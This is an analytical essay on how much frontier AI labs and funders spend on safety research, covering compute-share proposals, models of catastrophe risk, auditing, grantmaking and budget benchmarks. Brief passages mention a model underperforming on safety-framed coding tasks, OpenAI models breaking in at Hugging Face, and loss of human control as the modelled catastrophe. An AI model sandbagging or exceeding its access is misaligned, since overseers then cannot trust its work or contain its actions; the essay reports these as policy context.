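In 2026, people who wanted to slow AI development began to set safety budgets in compute. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways to "pace" AI development, or control how soon more capable models arrive. If a lab slows its capability research, it has spare chips, and somebody has to decide how to use them.

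Compute is a convenient unit for this decision because labs can use the same chips to train a model, test it for dangerous behaviour or answer customers' questions. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Lifland adds that almost any slowdown would require auditors to know how labs use their compute, because a lab could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips.

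### Minimum shares for safety and customers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require frontier labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. Safety would get at least five-sixths of the compute that doesn't serve customers, far more than the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

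The customer minimum lets labs keep earning money while they do less capability research. The group gives 70% and 25% as examples, without deriving them. It is confident that aggressive slowing would be good once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it recommends trials with a safety minimum of 5–20%.

### Gan's model of a lab

The economist Li Gan published a model in October 2026 (revised in November) that calculates what dividing a lab's compute between safety, capability and customers might achieve. In the model, a regulator seeks the lowest chance of catastrophe within fixed limits on lost services and delay. It therefore calculates how best to use a given sacrifice of services and time, but not whether that sacrifice is large enough.

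At "full speed", the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At this speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. During this takeoff period, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75% at full speed.

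In any month, the risk is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the risk of having a model of that capability in use, and *k* is the risk of making a more capable one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the risk in every later month. If the lab uses 5% of its compute for safety, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so halving the risk takes about eight months.

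More safety compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn from watching the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% makes overall learning only about a fifth faster.

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's main case takes it from customers and lets them lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff. Safety then gets a constant 14.8% of compute, and customers' share falls to 35.2%. Because learning is 36% faster, the monthly risk is 17% lower than at full speed by month six and 43% lower by month 18. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%.

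These are shares of all compute. Anthropic calculated its 6% as a share of R&D compute, and by that measure safety's share in Gan's lab starts at 9% and rises to 23%.

### Why early safety research protects more

A schedule that changes over time cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% with the same loss to customers. The lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5% when it has made half the total capability gain. A much simpler schedule, which gives safety 25.8% of compute for the first 30% of the capability gain and 5% afterwards, cuts the chance to 52%.

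Progress is slow at first. By Gan's formulas, the first 30% takes about 12 of the 18 months, and reaching the halfway point takes about 15. The simple schedule therefore means a year of heavy safety research followed by six months at the old share.

Early findings are more valuable because they reduce the risk in every later month, and three-quarters of the full-speed risk falls in the second half of the capability gain. Customers also lose less when the lab takes compute from them early. By the end of the takeoff, the lab has eight times as many chips and much better models, so the same share of its compute is worth about 8.5 times as much to customers as at the start.

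The baseline makes early spending look especially good because it assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Researchers therefore learn as much from a quarter of the lab's chips in month one as from a quarter in month 18, when the lab has eight times as many. That seems doubtful for experiments that need large models. Gan shows that if the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute, the growth in compute is no longer a reason to spend early, though the other reasons remain.

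The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, arguing that risk is highest then and that an extra month is more useful when very capable AIs can help with safety research. It therefore considers fixed compute shares second best to a well-run limit on risk, because fixed shares add most of their extra time at lower capability levels. Gan's baseline leaves out this help from AIs, but Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during the takeoff before the best schedule could raise safety's share relative to customers'. By the same formula, even a tenfold rise would not be enough at full speed. This result doesn't show when to slow capability research, although Gan's schedules that do slow it mostly do so early as well.

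### Who should give up the compute

A lab can give safety research more compute by taking it from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays capability advances, which gives safety researchers more time but also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. In the baseline, the extra time matters more. A percentage point of the lab's compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than one taken from customers, and delays the end of the takeoff by about three days.

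Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, because a slower lab takes longer to give them better models. It also delays the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs chips for capability research and customers can have them. If customers could use all of those chips, their share of the lab's compute would jump from 45% to 95%. Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research would then lose customers 68% more in services than taking it from them directly, so taking it from customers would reduce risk with less loss to them. If customers could use no more than their original 45%, taking the point from capability research would lose them 6% less, and the compute should come from there.

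Customers are a better source of compute than capability research if they can use more than 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff, and a worse one if they can use less. This threshold rises as customers give up more compute, because each further cut hurts them more. Once they have lost about 30% of the value of their services, capability research is the better source even if customers could use every spare chip after the takeoff.

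The table gives the chance of catastrophe for three levels of sacrifice. In the last two columns, the lab may also take compute from capability research.

| Services lost | Constant safety share, customers pay | Changing share, customers pay | Either may pay, customers can later use 95% | Either may pay, customers can later use 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 41% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
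| 69.1% | 31% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

When a lab diverts the smallest amount of compute to safety, timing affects the risk far more than whether the compute comes from customers or capability research. With the largest amount, taking compute from customers alone reduces the risk little further, and slowing capability research removes a good deal of what remains. Even the best schedule in the table leaves about a one-in-seven chance of losing control of AI, which few people would call adequate.

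### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which introduced it "for the sake of example" and called it highly uncertain. In the same example, a strict regime of risk limits reduces the chance to around 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. Gan says that this is a modelling choice and that the results are not estimates of real probabilities. No experiment has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

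Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result. In every row below, safety gets a constant share of about 15%, and the extra compute comes from customers.

| Assumption | Chance at full speed | Chance with extra safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Lower risk at full speed | 25% | 16% |
| Much lower risk at full speed | 5% | 3% |
| A year's pause cuts the risk to 30%, not 40% | 75% | 52% |
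| A year's pause cuts the risk only to 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| The earliest findings lose half their effect by the end | 87% | 77% |
| The danger continues at full strength after the takeoff | Almost 100% | 99% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, tripling its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, compared with 17 points in the baseline, though customers give up the same services in both cases. Productivity also changes the full-speed figure, because the lab already spends 5% on safety.

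Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the compute shares before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator loses very little by not knowing, because the best fixed shares are within 0.3 points of the best informed choice unless safety work also advances capability. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the regulator has already decided how much customers will lose, and the model doesn't test whether weak research is worth that loss.

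The 63.5% threshold barely depends on the length of the takeoff or the initial level of risk, but it depends heavily on how people value AI services. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of the compute customers get. If the value of extra compute falls off faster than that, the compute for safety should come from capability research even when customers could use every spare chip. If it falls off more slowly, the compute should come from customers even when they couldn't use any spare chips.

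### One lab's accounts

The lab's starting division of compute also matters. If a lab has 65% of its compute in capability research instead of 50%, each percentage point it moves out of capability research delays progress less, and the threshold rises to 97%. In Gan's main case, the compute for safety should always come from capability research if that research has more than 64% of the lab's compute, and always from customers' share if it has less than 42%.

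Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% went to other uses in that half-year, which is above the 64% mark. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so customers were already getting less than they wanted.

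The 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research as well as capability research. If free users and internal work unrelated to research took ten percentage points of it, capability research would have at most 63%, just below the mark. Gan accepts that the true share could be below the mark. The figures are also shares of money rather than chips, and other estimates that Gan cites differ widely, with research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

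### Deciding what counts as capability research

Two proposals from November 2026 suggest how a lab could sort its computing jobs. Dean and Larsen propose that labs publish totals from their job databases, perhaps every two weeks. Their website illustrates this with an invented lab before and after a slowdown.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
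| Serving customers, other use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research loses 46 points in this example. Customers get 32, and safety research gets at most seven, because its row can also include other work. In Gan's main case, customers instead give up compute so that safety can have more. Dean and Larsen mainly want to gain time. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improving AI, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

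Westover and Sheffield point out that the easiest rule to enforce would count everything a lab does as capability research. They reject it because labs would then have no compute outside the limit for safety research or for giving the public access to models. Their definition exempts narrow safety work and narrow product development, and treats jobs that use very little compute as negligible. If auditors found the exemptions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping them. Safety research would then compete with capability research for the same limited compute, so a rule meant to reduce risk could lead labs to do less safety research.

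### Checking the shares

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that a lab's disclosed compute goes where the lab says it goes, and that there is no undisclosed compute. The second check is harder, since good records of known chips don't reveal unknown ones. A lab's totals could also be wrong because it misclassified jobs or because someone outside the company did part of the work. Dean and Larsen propose that each lab publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as having little effect on capability, and that misreporting carry legal liability.

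Labs would have to keep better records than they do now. Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for its 6% figure, and it states in its registration statement that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". As Gan notes, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no share of compute for safety research. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. That criticism is a little harsh, given how detailed these proposals are, but no government has tried to enforce one.

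Some researchers would limit models' capabilities instead of compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Labs would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such limits would do some good but less than other ways of slowing down, and that labs could game them (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A limit on capability also doesn't specify how much safety research a lab must do before the next advance.

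### Safety research that also raises capability

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It would let labs choose how to use their safety compute if they published the results and most of the code. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, for example to keep a model's design secret, but would make sure that any capability gains were still made public.

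Publication also has drawbacks. A lab that fears giving away its best methods may run its safety experiments on older systems, where the findings are less useful. Any published capability gains would also reach competitors in China, which conflicts with the group's hope that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to copy. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% to limit the damage while regulators adjust the rules, since that share would be tolerable even if labs in effect used it all for capability work.

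Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the overlap matters. Suppose safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as the same compute would in capability research. If the safety share stays at 14.5%, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But progress is faster, so customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this could have required more safety research with the same loss to customers, and reduced the chance of catastrophe by another 5.4 percentage points.

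The overlap does more harm when a lab does little other capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the lab spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety. The overlap adds one-fifth of the safety share, another 5%, which doubles the effective amount of capability research. In Gan's formulas, this raises the chance of catastrophe from about 12% to 19%. It also cuts the delay in finishing the takeoff from about 15 months to about ten, which is within the 12-month limit that Gan sets because a rival might overtake the lab.

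## What an extra dollar of safety research would buy

Gan's results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Charities and governments that fund the research often use a more practical test and consider spending too low if good projects go unfunded. This test doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster, but somebody still has to judge which projects are good.

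Funders usually judge a project by whether it beats other uses of the same money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how the foundation tries to equalize marginal returns, so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds, which also cover global health and farm animals. Suppose its last dollar for global health produces $10 of benefit. The foundation would then reject a safety project that produces $5 per dollar, although society would gain if somebody paid for it. A funder can therefore spend its money sensibly and still leave worthwhile projects unfunded.

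### Recent grant rounds

Britain's Alignment Project, the best-documented recent case, drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged every entry on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and team strength, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board chose 60. The institute puts the awards at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

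The institute did not report how much applicants asked for or how good the rejected proposals were. The 41 proposals it shortlisted and then rejected are the most likely to have been good, and funding them at the average award would have cost about £18 million. If one in ten of the roughly 700 rejected at the first stage also deserved funding, the total would be about £50 million. That is a lot for this fund but small for the field, since Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for a single group, Redwood Research.

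Other rounds had similar odds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a separate programme to protect infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a blog's grants for projects on any subject.

| Round | Applications | Awards | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60, of up to £1 million each | At most 7.5% |
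| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20, of up to £200,000 each | At most 6.7% |
| ACX Grants 2025, all subjects | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

Astral Codex Ten was the frankest of these funders about its rejections. It told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had "great ideas" it could not fund, sometimes because it lacked the money and sometimes because it could not evaluate the ideas in enough depth.

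The 2025 call for technical safety research from Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, shows how quickly good projects can appear. Before the call opened, Favaloro, a grantmaker there, wrote that when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) allowed for spending substantially more than the planned $40 million if the applications were good enough. According to Coefficient Giving, the call helped its technical safety funding more than triple in a year, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, and the 2025 money went to over 200 projects.

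These accounts are consistent if many of the projects did not exist until a funder asked for them. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) gives an example from the same team. A researcher asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and later a start-up that uses mathematical proof to check software. A tally of unfunded proposals taken before those conversations would have listed this researcher's unmet need as $10,000.

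### Why a high rejection rate proves little

Suppose one fund receives 100 proposals, of which 30 are good, and has money for ten. It rejects 90% and leaves at least 20 good projects unfunded. A second fund receives 800 proposals, of which 60 are good, and pays for all 60. It rejects 92.5% and leaves no good project unfunded. The second fund has enough money, even though its rejection rate is higher.

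The rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. Open Philanthropy initially asked for only 300 words and told researchers to have "a low bar" for applying, partly because it wanted to learn how much demand existed. A call like that attracts half-formed ideas from people who may not take the money. Researchers also send the same project to several funders. If one of four funders accepts it, the statistics include three rejections of a project that went ahead.

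A funder's opinion of the projects it turned down depends on who judged them. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 research areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew. A commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers don't understand the hardest technical problems well, and so pass over work that specialists think might help. If so, Favaloro's search would have missed some excellent projects because the searchers did not recognise them.

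In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones". This is more direct evidence than any rejection rate. But the foundation names staff time, not money, as its main constraint, so the refusals may not show that spending is inadequate by the funders' benchmark.

### Money that waits for grantmakers

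lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can vet projects or find founders for new ones. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody takes the job, lukeprog expects that the money will usually sit in an account for another year. An extra dollar given to such a funder would buy nothing in the meantime, even while good projects went without.

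The post was a job advertisement, and readers challenged it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that at least five organizations could use another $10 million well. In response, lukeprog said that some groups want to avoid depending on one funder, some are waiting for a review, and some could do useful things with more money but nothing good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. More grantmakers would not help a group below that bar, but more money might, by lowering the bar.

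The foundation's actions provide some evidence for the shortage. It closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026, although it expected to give more to that field during the year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that the foundation wanted its staff to look for gaps instead. A funder short only of cash would not have needed to redeploy its staff.

But I suspect money can ease this shortage fairly quickly. Over 1,500 people applied for the jobs, according to a rejection email an applicant posted under lukeprog's appeal. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a new funding platform, offers evaluators 2% of the sums they recommend, or about $400,000 for a first round of $20 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many of its numbers are guesses, reports that the platform Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with a staff of one. Manifund could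 do this because it lets outsiders make the decisions. Those grants averaged about $26,000, so this approach may not work for founding a large institute. But Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals, and in August 2026 it committed about as much to AI safety as in all of 2025. Nobody can know yet whether the quicker decisions were as good.

### People, models and compute

Coefficient Giving also says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. When researchers are scarce, the average cost per researcher is a poor guide to what the next dollar buys. Suppose 600 researchers cost $300,000 each, or $180 million in total. Funders double the budget but can find only 60 more researchers that year, and competition for staff raises costs until the rest is spent. The average cost rises to about $545,000 per researcher, but the extra $180 million has added only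 60 researchers, at $3 million each, ten times the original average.

An extra dollar buys less safety research when it goes toward hiring from the labs, since Coefficient Giving notes that safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. A charity that hires one of them may gain a good researcher without adding to the world's total safety research, unless that person would otherwise have worked on capabilities or does more useful work outside the company.

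Many people want to join the field. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, admits 4–7% of applicants to cohorts of around 100, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the applicants would have done well. Experienced supervisors are probably scarcer than applicants. Similarly, lukeprog says that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many beginner grantmakers before it needs more managers.

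Funding can produce mentors, but slowly. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the program that became MATS. The grant was $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, and some of them can train others. A training grant made in 2026 might therefore do most of its good after 2030, which is a serious drawback if the most dangerous models arrive before then. Coefficient Giving concludes that funders should hurry, because organizations need time to hire and plan, and money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

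Outside researchers also need models to study. Work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for independent researchers, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project. Funders can pay for the compute. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a grant can't give researchers access to the internals of an unreleased model unless the lab agrees, so for research that needs this access, the next dollar may be worth more inside the lab than outside.

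### Paying AI systems to do the research

AI agents could make safety research less limited by the supply of researchers. An agent can propose an experiment, write the code, run it, examine the result and try again, all on rented compute. A funder could then buy more research within days, without waiting years for new scientists to train.

How much money the field could usefully spend this way depends on how much of the checking computers can do. Suppose each agent produces one result a day and a researcher can check one result a day. If people must check everything, each researcher can keep up with only one agent. If a computer can reliably check nine results in ten, each researcher can keep up with ten. At $200,000 of compute per agent per year, 600 researchers could then use $1.2 billion of compute a year, nearly seven times the $180 million that the researchers themselves cost in the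 earlier example.

This is why some funders are interested in mathematical work on alignment, where software can verify a proof. Verifying automatically that a model has no hidden aims is much harder. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from the new non-profit Resolution, sets out a plan to combine researchers with large amounts of compute for partly automated research. Resolution thinks AI is now good enough to make real progress in theory, and that theorists have more ways to tell whether a result is right than experimenters trying to raise a score.

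A funder that doubts whether a grantee can absorb so much money can make part of the grant conditional. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Holding back compute money could also buy more research. If agents get twice as productive per dollar every year, $1 million kept for a year buys twice as much, though the findings arrive a year later. That is a reason to pay for people early and for compute later, unless the danger comes sooner than expected.

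Automated research has its own problems. Coefficient Giving sees a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a funding plan. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research. Because the same agents can also speed up capability research, they help safety only if safety research gains more from them than capability research does, or if the lab gives safety research a larger share of their time.

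### Measuring what the money bought

The closest thing to a published marginal return is Mendel's remark that the foundation's technical safety team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants over about a year, and thinks its impact per dollar stayed about the same. That would be impressive, because if impact grew with the square root of spending, tripling the budget would reduce impact per dollar by 42%. With the constant effectiveness in Jones's shorter calculation, the next dollar would buy only about a third as much as it did before the increase.

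But the team was evaluating its own grants, many of which had barely started. It also tripled its staff along with its money. Tripling the money alone would probably have bought less, since grantmakers would have had a third as much time for each dollar.

Counting papers would not give a better answer, because a paper that renames a known problem counts as much as one that finds a way to catch a deceptive model. Agents that can write papers will also make the count easier to inflate. Some valuable results also look like failures. Resolution aims to make alignment more reliable or to find out why it is hard, and learning why it is hard could prevent a disaster if it led a lab not to build a dangerous system.

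Staff counts measure only what went into the research, and not very accurately. One commenter on lukeprog's post extrapolated from older estimates to about 1,400 people in AI safety, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the method missed lab staff and academics. Even a perfect count would be the same whether the 60 researchers in the earlier example cost $300,000 or $3 million each, so it couldn't show whether they were good value.

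A funder could learn more by using a lottery for borderline proposals. Suppose it funds the best 40 of 100, rejects the worst 30, and draws lots to fund 15 of the 30 in between. Three years later, it compares the 15 winners with the 15 losers, including any losers who found money elsewhere. The difference is an estimate of what the marginal grants bought, but a rough one, because a few projects may account for most of the value. If one project in 50 leads to a breakthrough, there is only a 26% chance that the winners include at least one.

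The funder would still need a way to score the results. One option is a kind of experiment that Open Philanthropy wanted to see more of, in which researchers plant hidden bad behaviour in a model and test whether safety methods can find or remove it. Suppose independent testers prepare 100 such models. A team with $1 million develops a method that catches 40, and a similar team with $2 million develops one that catches 55. The second million has cut the number missed from 60 to 45, or by a quarter.

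To estimate the marginal return, suppose a lab's remaining expected damage is $10 billion a year, all of it from hidden behaviour that its tests miss. If the method worked equally well on real cases, it would remove a quarter of that damage, which would be worth $2.5 billion a year. If only a thousandth of the improvement carried over to real cases, it would be worth $2.5 million a year, which would still more than repay the second million. The fraction that carries over is unknown, and it could be zero for a model that is better at hiding its aims than the researchers were at planting them. Labs could begin to estimate it by checking whether the methods that score best on planted behaviour would also have caught real incidents, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face.

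## The same budget judged by each benchmark

Suppose a lab, larger than the one in earlier sections, spends $20 billion a year on R&D, of which $1.2 billion, or 6%, goes to safety research. The lab is about the size of Anthropic, whose R&D expense in the first half of 2026 was nearly $20 billion at an annual rate. The lab's 6% safety share matches Anthropic's estimate of the share of its own R&D compute that went to safety in July.

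Some benchmarks require figures besides R&D spending. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, of which 57% went to R&D. With the same proportions, the invented lab would have total costs of $35 billion and revenue of $33 billion, and would spend $18 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives Anthropic's anticipated value when it goes public as $1.8–2 trillion, so assume this lab is worth $2 trillion. As with the earlier lab, suppose that without safety research its models would have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster.

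| Benchmark | Required sum | Gap | Verdict on $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of R&D (Bengio and colleagues) | $6.7 billion | $5.5 billion short | Too little |
| Narrow drug share, 29.7% of R&D (EFPIA) | $5.9 billion | $4.7 billion short | Too little |
| Broad drug share, 67.3% of R&D (EFPIA) | $13.5 billion | $12.3 billion short | Too little |
| Aircraft certification share | No sound figure | – | None |
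| Security, 10.9% of IT spending (IANS and Artico Search) | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion short | Too little |
| Security in retail, 5.8% of IT spending (RH-ISAC and IANS) | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion over | Enough |
| Security, 0.69% of revenue (IANS and Artico Search) | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion over | Enough |
| Constant compute share, 23% of R&D (Gan) | $4.6 billion | $3.4 billion short | Too little |
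| Early compute share, 34% of R&D (Gan) | $6.8 billion | $5.6 billion short | Too little |
| 37% of the owners' expected loss (Gordon and Loeb) | At most $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion over | Too much |
| 37% of everyone's expected loss (Gordon and Loeb) | At most $3.7 billion | $2.5 billion below | Not too much |

Counting the verdicts wouldn't show whether the lab spends enough, because several rows cover different work from what the lab's $1.2 billion pays for, and one security survey produces both a "too little" and an "enough". The retail verdict is especially sensitive to which companies are counted. Including those that the survey's average left out raises the share to about 6.6% and the required sum to $1.2 billion, which is what the lab spends.

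Revenue is a poor benchmark for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Tully puts its revenue at $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. A safety budget fixed in dollars would have fallen by about 60% as a share of revenue from one quarter to the next.

The two compute rows convert Gan's shares of all compute into shares of research compute, and assume that the lab's money divides the same way. The 34% share applies for roughly the first year of the takeoff, then drops to 9%, or $1.8 billion. The 34% is close to one-third only by coincidence, because it depends on Gan's advance decision that customers may lose 11.5% of the value of their services. By the same formulas, a constant safety share would be 12% of research compute ($2.5 billion for this lab) if customers could lose only 2.3%, and 48% ($9.6 billion) if they could lose 69.1%.

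The last two rows are upper limits on the spending that expected losses could justify. If the disaster wiped out the lab's whole value, its owners' expected loss would be $2 billion a year, and the limit would be 37% of that, or $0.74 billion. The lab already spends more than this, and about a third of the limit based on everyone's losses.

### How far definitions move the result

The $1.2 billion excludes safeguard operations, and labs rarely disclose the cost of these. In Dean and Larsen's invented compute disclosure, misuse filters take 4% of compute and research with little effect on capability takes another 4%. If this lab also split its spending equally between the two, adding safeguard operations would double its safety spending to $2.4 billion. The table shows two of the benchmarks recalculated on that assumption, and then with the lab's total costs as the denominator. Safeguard operations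 are outside R&D, so the one-third calculation also adds their $1.2 billion to the budget, raising it to $21.2 billion.

| What counts | Safety spending | One-third benchmark | 10.9% security benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, original denominators | $1.2 billion | $5.5 billion short | $0.8 billion short |
| Safety research and safeguard operations | $2.4 billion | $4.7 billion short | $0.4 billion over |
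| Safety research, as a share of total costs | $1.2 billion | $10.5 billion short | $2.6 billion short |
| Safety research and safeguard operations, as a share of total costs | $2.4 billion | $9.3 billion short | $1.4 billion short |

The lab falls short of the one-third benchmark under every definition here, although the gap under the strictest definition is more than twice the gap under the most generous. The lab meets the security benchmark if safeguard operations count and the denominator is still IT spending, but not if the denominator is total costs. Safeguard operations arguably should count, since most of what companies spend on cybersecurity pays for running defences.

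The lab also passes only if its safeguards cost at least $0.8 billion. Heath (2026) specifies in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's 20% is added to the compute used for monitored inference (running finished models), not for all internal inference. At that rate, the lab would have to monitor about $4 billion of inference, out of $18 billion for compute and infrastructure, to pass.

Total costs are also uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures, training made up only 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. If $20 billion of R&D made up the same share of a lab's expenses, its total costs would be $47 billion instead of $35 billion, and one-third of them would be nearly $16 billion. A lab that pays its safety researchers partly in shares will also understate its safety budget if it counts only cash. Tully's adjusted figures for Anthropic leave out staff share awards and some other items, which together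 come to about $2.3 billion for the half-year.

A lab can also reach one-third by cutting its other research, without doing any more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, research with little effect on capability makes up 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or 6%. After the slowdown, it makes up 11 of 30, or 37%. Most of that rise comes from the cut in capability research. The lab here could keep its safety budget at $1.2 billion, cut capability research from $18.8 billion to $2.4 billion, and meet the benchmark exactly. That might well make the world safer than an extra $5.5 billion of safety research would, but the share alone doesn't show whether a lab cut capability research or added safety research.

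### What a country should spend

The expected-damage calculations answer a different question, because they weigh a whole society's spending against its losses. Jones's 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Split among five labs of this size, it would be $62 billion each, or three times a lab's entire R&D budget.

So suppose instead that the United States has five such labs, and that governments and charities add $0.5 billion, for a national total of $6.5 billion a year. That money pays for itself if it lowers the chance of every American's death by one in 520,000, at $10 million a life. Whether it is enough depends on which calculation one accepts:

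- Shulman and Thornley's cautious programme has the government spend at most about $1 billion a year on AI. The five labs' money doesn't count towards it. The $10 million that Congress allowed for the federal AI safety institute in 2024 is 1% of that sum, though it leaves out research grants from other agencies.
- Jones's shorter calculation, with consistent units, gives $34 billion a year for a 1% risk of extinction, about five times the national total.
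- Jones's published conclusion, at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios, is 48 times the total.
- Jones's full model with consistent units gives zero for a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.9 trillion, for a 10% risk.

Jones's figures all cover every kind of mitigation, so a country that fell short could make up the difference with inspections or slower development. Jones also told Gilson that he couldn't name the exact right number, and the range of figures, from nothing to trillions, supports this.

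### Five tests of a comparison

The benchmarks differ in how well they fit AI safety research. The table compares the activity each benchmark counts, who suffers if that activity fails, whether anyone already knows how to do it, where the benchmark's number came from, and whether an outsider could check it.

| Benchmark | Same activity? | Who bears the harm | Methods | Origin of the number | Outside check |
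|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of R&D | Partly; the list is wider | Mostly outsiders | Mostly still to be invented | Judgement | Possible for compute |
| Drug share | No, mostly running tests | Patients | Mostly known | Law | Regulators see the tests; companies report the costs |
| Certification share | No, mostly checking designs | Passengers and crew | Known, though weaker for software | Law | Regulators see the evidence; costs are private |
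| Security share | No, mostly running defences | The company and its customers | Mostly on sale | Habit | Survey answers only |
| 37% ceiling | Any extra protection | The company, or everyone in the wider version | Assumed | Optimisation | The formula, but not the inputs |
| Expected damage | Mitigation of every kind | Society | Assumed | Optimisation | The formula, but not the inputs |
| Gan's compute shares | Yes | Society | Assumed rate of learning | Optimisation within a chosen limit | Possible for compute |

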